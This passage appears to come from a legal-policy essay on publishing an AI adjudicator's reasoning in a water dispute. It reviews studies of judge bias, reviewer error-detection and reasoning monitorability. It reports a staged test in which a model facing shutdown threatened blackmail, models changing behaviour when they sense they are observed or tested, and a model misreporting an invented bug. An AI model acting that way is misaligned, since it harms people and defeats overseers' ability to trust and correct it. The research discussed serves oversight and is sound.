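Repeating a case doesn't remove a bias that affects every run. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that if an AI judge favors whichever answer comes first, the majority result will have the same bias. If the operator always puts the utility's submissions first, all 20 runs could favor the utility, and a 20 to 0 tally would make the bias look like certainty. The operator could guard against this by reversing the order in half the runs. The paper also found that a judge model agreed with itself 86% of the time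 but different judge models agreed only 76% of the time, so the choice of model may matter more than random variation between runs.

Human judges also often disagree. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compared decisions on whether to release defendants on a personal bond. Different judges made the same decision in similar cases only 50% to 60% of the time, while each judge was consistent with her own decisions at least about 60% of the time. Because the cases weren't identical, some of the differences may have been justified, and these percentages can't be compared with the models' 86%. The figures still suggest that the parties to a human decision often don't know how much it depended on who made it.

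For the water case, the most relevant legal research is on the ordinary meaning of words. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can reliably answer new questions about ordinary meaning and concluded that training on huge amounts of text is not enough to prepare them for this task. It also cites a distinction between a model that gives inconsistent answers and one whose answers don't measure how people use the words. Publishing the tally would expose only inconsistency, since a model could answer 20 times out of 20 that "cut off" includes a trickle when most of the town's residents would say otherwise.

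### Telling a model that it has an audience

Publishing a model's reasoning may change how it reasons in later cases if its instructions say that people will read the text. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested a version of this on 11 models, using exam questions that contained hints. Some of the instructions told the model that researchers were monitoring and logging its reasoning, and asked it to make sure the text was accurate.

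The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials without the note and 21.8% with it. The 95% interval for the effect runs from a fall of about 1.4 percentage points to a rise of about 3.8. Stronger wording raised the rate by at most 6.3 points. The rate rose for some models and fell for others, with Claude Opus 4 going from 7.0% to 15.0% and Grok 4 from 21.4% to 18.4%. Each model had only about 200 trials with the note and 200 without, so some of this variation is probably chance.

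These rates are not comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had no influence to report. When he asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes about 99% of the time. His inference that they saw the hints and chose not to report them goes too far, because the question suggests that there was a hint, and a model can find it by rereading the exam question.

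Mehta also ordered the models to look for hints and say whether they would follow them. The models then mentioned the hint every time, but also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. Their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they followed the misleading hints more often. An operator who ordered an adjudicator to declare every possible influence might get worse rulings and a record full of false declarations.

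*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) found that observation did affect a model's style. In 100 sessions with different instructions, four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. The study measured variety of vocabulary as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. From the first round of a debate to the last, this ratio rose by about 24% to 25% when the instructions said that people were evaluating the debate, and by 22.2% when they said an automated system was. It rose by 17.7% when the model had an audience that was not evaluating it, and the model's messages were longest in that condition.

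The difference in vocabulary is modest, and part of it may come from length, because longer texts repeat more words. The notice about monitoring also told the copies that the observers were judging their ethics and how they described themselves. That would be unusual to tell a debater on this topic, and even more unusual in a dispute about water. The experiment measured how the copies wrote, not whether they reached different conclusions.

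Anthropic's work on activations provides stronger evidence that awareness of being tested can change what a model does. In a staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" were present in its activations before it wrote anything. When the researchers suppressed those patterns and similar ones, it threatened blackmail some of the time. Suppressing patterns is a crude intervention that may have had other effects, and blackmail is very different from charter interpretation. Still, a court that tests a model on old disputes should make the test files look like real ones, because the model may behave better when it detects a test.

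No experiment has yet tested whether an AI adjudicator's verdicts change when it is told that a court will publish its reasoning. A court could test this by running the water case with and without a sentence announcing publication. It would need about 360 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in findings of breach from 70% to 60%, so 20 of each would be too few.

### Rewarding a model for how its record looks

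Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and strengthens whatever earns a high score. Other models, called graders, often assign the scores. If graders score the reasoning text, training can make that text less revealing.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see reasoning text during reinforcement learning, but such a rule can fail by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's account of how graders did see the text in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI gave evidence that this had not made the text less useful for monitoring, and the reviewer, who works outside the company, mostly agrees with its analysis. So one lapse need not ruin a model's reasoning text, but a court could not have discovered this one from the text alone.

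Training on what a model writes can also change how it behaves, sometimes for the better. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write honest reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it on uninterrupted tasks, including one that required a report on work containing an invented software bug. On a scale from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting it as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they suppressed the activation patterns that the training had strengthened, the score rose back to 0.22, so in this case the training had changed more than how the model talked.

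The full record of a case includes the model's version and settings but not what its developer rewarded in training. A court that wants this information would have to ask for it in the contract.

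## Experiments on reviewers: does more disclosure help people find errors?

Reading all 600,000 words of reasoning text in the water case would take a reviewer 40 hours, while reading the ruling would take 16 minutes. If a court decided 1,000 cases of this size in a year, one person could read every ruling in less than seven working weeks. Reading all the reasoning text would take 40,000 hours, a full year of work for 20 people, and they would still have to check it against the charter.

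The reading would be worthwhile if it led reviewers to errors they would otherwise miss. In experiments on people who check AI answers, extra material sometimes helps, but it can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Most participants were students, office workers or people recruited online. They checked things like apartment prices, maths problems and short moral arguments, and none of them had to read anything close to 600,000 words.

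### Seeing inside a simple model

In an early set of experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula simple enough to fit on a screen. Some participants saw how the formula worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom. Others saw the same predictions but not how the formula produced them.

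One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the formula priced it far too high. People who saw the formula's workings corrected the prediction less than people who did not, even though anyone who could see the number of bathrooms could have spotted the mistake. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices and 750 new participants.

Two later experiments, which brought the total to 3,800 people, suggest why. In one, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the formula, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the detail had distracted people from the apartment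 itself. If so, a court reviewer should form her own view of the charter before opening the record, and she needs something to point out what is unusual in the charter.

### Checking answers with and without the reasoning text

Reasoning text is easier to read than a formula, but there is far more of it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared people who had a model's reasoning text with people who had only its answer. The participants were high-school graduates, in five groups of 25. They received eight hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry, of which the model had got four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

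| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning text accepted more of the right answers than people who didn't, and the same share of the wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Accepting more right answers is a real benefit, since a court also wants reviewers to leave sound rulings alone. But supporters of disclosure usually want it to help reviewers catch errors, and these readers still accepted more than half of the wrong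 answers. People shown arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, though each figure comes from only about 100 judgments, and a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

The reasoning text also helped some readers more than others. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, those with the text judged 59% of answers correctly, against 47% for those with the answer alone. Among people who said they knew the solution at once, those with the text did worse, at 64% against 80%. Few judgments fell into this group, so the reversal may not be real. If it is, a layperson might gain more from the record than an expert on the charter would.

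The format of the text seems to matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) planted single errors in short pieces of AI reasoning, averaging about four steps, and showed them to 50 people in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the error-free texts. When the text announced a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the error-free texts. Slightly more participants preferred the format with the plan than the plain step-by-step one.

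Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a similar mismatch among 80 people checking maths answers. One group read ordinary reasoning, and the other read reasoning divided into labelled, self-contained steps, which made it about three times as long. The second group rated its reasoning as more useful but judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. A court should therefore not choose a format by asking reviewers which one they prefer.

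### Longer records

A rate of 95.5% on four steps is weak evidence about a run of 30,000 words. The nearest evidence on longer records comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer and log what they do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

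In the second study, people checked an agent's finished tasks using different summaries. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the third study, an improved display helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before.

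The list of requirements and assumptions is the most promising of these for fidelity review. A flowchart of the water case would show the adjudicator taking reasonable-sounding steps, such as reading the charter, consulting dictionaries and applying the result to the facts. A list of assumptions might include "the clause on repairs does not affect the meaning of 'cut off'", and a reviewer would then know to check that assumption.

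### Missing arguments and hidden influences

The published ruling in the water case leaves out an argument, and readers are poor at noticing omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about a moral situation, with the reasoning behind it. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had damaged the rest by removing a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the texts with contradictions and 66.3% of those with invented details, but in only 39.4% of those with missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound texts, and caught fewer real errors when the text sounded confident.

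The false alarms would matter to a busy court. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 rulings omit something important and that reviewers perform like these participants. They would catch about 20 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 147 of the other 950, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. Professional reviewers should do better than people paid to read a single text online. The experiment had no group that saw the judgment without its reasoning, so we cannot tell from it whether the reasoning helped.

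Readers also struggle to tell which parts of a model's reasoning influenced the rest. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it. They asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence from four options. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

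This result is less damning than it looks, because the test partly measures how a model moves from one phrase to the next. In the researchers' printed example, the influential sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which no sensible reader would choose as a reason. The result still gives a reviewer good cause to distrust her impression that the newborn or the dictionary determined the outcome of a run. To find out, she would have to change the file and run the case again, as the experiments on faithfulness also suggest.

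### Public acceptance

Disclosure might also make people more willing to accept rulings, a separate benefit that can conflict with finding errors. In the study by Park and colleagues, people who agreed with the AI's verdict tended to trust the system more, and those who trusted it more tended to catch fewer mistakes.

Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues tested whether openness makes people more willing to accept decisions, in experiments published in 2014. Participants read about decisions in schools, with different amounts of information about how they had been made. Openness increased acceptance, but decision-makers who met behind closed doors and then carefully justified the result usually gained as much acceptance as those who opened the whole process. An open process gained more only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. Few people would think an AI adjudicator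 met that ideal if it settled on an outcome at the word "newborn" and consulted the dictionaries afterwards.

Research on automated decisions supports a similar conclusion. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen asked Dutch participants to imagine an algorithm refusing a visa or flagging somebody for welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm public did, although the effects differed between the two situations. In 2020, de Fine Licht and a co-author argued that justifications could be enough to make public decisions by AI seem legitimate, without the harms of full transparency.

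There is less evidence about courts. Grimmelikhuijsen and Klijn found in a field experiment that watching a Dutch television series about judges increased people's trust in them. But a series about judges at work is very different from a transcript of their deliberations, and greater trust doesn't show that the judges deserved it.

### Ways to reduce the reading

Supporters of full disclosure can reply that nobody has to read everything. Kwoka and Dupey, in *Targeted Transparency as Regulation*, contrast laws that broadly open government files with laws that make companies publish particular facts in a set form. They would apply the second approach to government more often, though they acknowledge studies of company disclosure have found mixed results at best. A court could likewise keep the full record and direct attention to small parts of it.

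The simplest way is to make the record searchable. If "reduce" appeared 40 times and the reviewer read 100 words around each mention, she would finish in 16 minutes. But she has to trust that the operator has indexed every run, and she has to know what to search for. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who examined long reasoning texts found them repetitive and overwhelming, and looked in different places for errors. Access alone may not change much. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent's full log was always on the screen, but participants turned to it only 14 times in about 100 reviews.

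Auditing a random 50 of the 1,000 cases in full would take 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. If 50 of the 1,000 rulings had a serious omission, the sample would include at least one 93% of the time. If auditors caught only 39% of omissions, as Park's participants did, they would find at least one 63% of the time. This audit would almost certainly miss a fault that affected a single household.

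Audits can also deter misconduct. In Benjamin Olken's 2007 experiment on village road projects in Indonesia, telling officials that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. An operator that expected audits might similarly write its instructions more carefully. The court would have to trust that someone independent chose which cases to audit, and that the operator could not alter a record after learning that it had been selected.

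A court could instead open the record only when somebody appeals. If 50 parties appealed, the reading would again take 2,000 hours, but it would cover only cases in which at least one party saw a problem. However, parties would decide whether to appeal by reading the ruling, which may hide the problem. A household that lost because of an irrelevant detail might read a sensible discussion of dictionaries and give up. This approach therefore relies on the published reasons, which the record was supposed to check. Publishing the tally would help, since a party who lost by 11 to 9 would have more reason to appeal than one who lost by 20 to 0.

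The parties have a stronger motive than any official to search for errors, and some experimental evidence supports using them. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people answering questions about a story they had not read were right 60% of the time unaided, and 88% of the time after two AI models had argued for opposite answers, quoting the story. A reviewer who has not read the record is in a similar position. But those debaters were evenly matched, while a utility can pay for a far more thorough search than a household can. Also, neither party has a reason to report a fault that harms only the next household.

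### AI tools that read the record

An AI tool could go through 600,000 words much faster than a person, and would cost the household less than an expert. But the evidence so far suggests that such tools can miss evidence they have access to. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by AI agents and found that in 72% of them, the log contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The presence of clues in the logs is encouraging for disclosure, but the agents' failure to act on them is a reason to be wary of leaving the search to AI. A tool built to look for contradictions might do better than agents busy with a task.

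When Park and colleagues gave AI models the same damaged texts, the models caught contradictions and inventions with high accuracy but, like people, were much less reliable on omissions. A tool can also mislead while following its rules, as *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) found in automated detectors that label agents' behaviour. In the water case, a tool that flags any argument a party raised and the ruling ignored would report no problem if the utility had never mentioned the clause on repairs.

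A court would need to test a tool on records whose errors people had already found. Researchers are building collections of such records for computer tasks. *AgentHorizon* (2026) has 523 successful and 850 unsuccessful records for testing AI judges, and *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether a monitor can pick out decisions that a user should confirm. Building a collection for rulings would be hard because people disagree about what counts as an error. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained annotators inspected each step of long agent records, and their agreement about errors was moderate, at 0.538 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

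Using a tool moves some of the court's trust from the adjudicator to the tool and its supplier. The court can limit this by requiring the tool to quote the passages behind each warning, so that a person can check them, and by buying the tool from a company other than the adjudicator's supplier. The court should also be cautious when the tool gives no warning, since *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* concludes that reasoning text is better suited to flagging unreliable answers than to certifying correct ones.

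### Using the six contrary runs

Suppose the utility appeals in the water case and the court gives its reviewer the record. She first reads the ruling and the charter and writes down what she thinks "cut off" means. She then looks at the six contrary runs. Reading them all would take 12 hours, but a search for the charter's clause numbers would quickly show that all six cite the clause on repairs and that the ruling never does. If she didn't think of that search, she could read any one of the six in two hours and find the same argument.

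The reviewer can check an argument about the charter against the charter itself, without knowing whether the clause really led those runs to their answer. The test by Levy and colleagues suggests that she would be bad at working that out. The utility can argue that the drafters wrote "cut off or reduce" when they meant both, so "cut off" alone must mean a complete stop. The household can answer that a clause permitting interruptions has to list each kind, while a clause guaranteeing a hearing protects people from losing a usable supply. If the reviewer agrees with the household and upholds the ruling, she will still have answered an objection that the ruling left out.

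She could also ask the operator to run the case 20 more times with an instruction to discuss the clause. If findings of breach fell from 14 to 4, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and she would have good reason to think the majority runs had overlooked something important. She could conclude very little from a fall to 12.

The contrary runs would not reveal the newborn's influence, which appears in the majority runs, and reading those would take another 28 hours. A tool could list the personal details that each run mentions before it reaches an outcome. The reviewer could then delete these details from the file one at a time, rerunning the case after each deletion. If she had only the ruling, she would have no reason to suspect that the newborn had influenced it.

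The tally of runs alone may not help a reviewer find errors. Lim and colleagues tested a format that showed the reasoning that had won a majority vote, with a score for how far the runs agreed. Participants found the planted error 73.2% of the time, well below the rate for plain step-by-step text, and nobody chose this format as their favourite. But they did not see the reasoning of the runs that disagreed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) names accurate sources and visible inconsistencies as promising ways to stop people relying on wrong answers. A dissenting run that quotes a clause of the charter provides both.

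A court could therefore require the ruling to include the tally and a response to the best argument from the contrary runs. At 300 words, this would add about a minute of reading. Someone would still have to check that the operator had chosen the best argument rather than the easiest to answer. If only one run in 20 had noticed the clause on repairs, a reviewer who read three runs at random would miss it 85% of the time, so she would need to search all 20.
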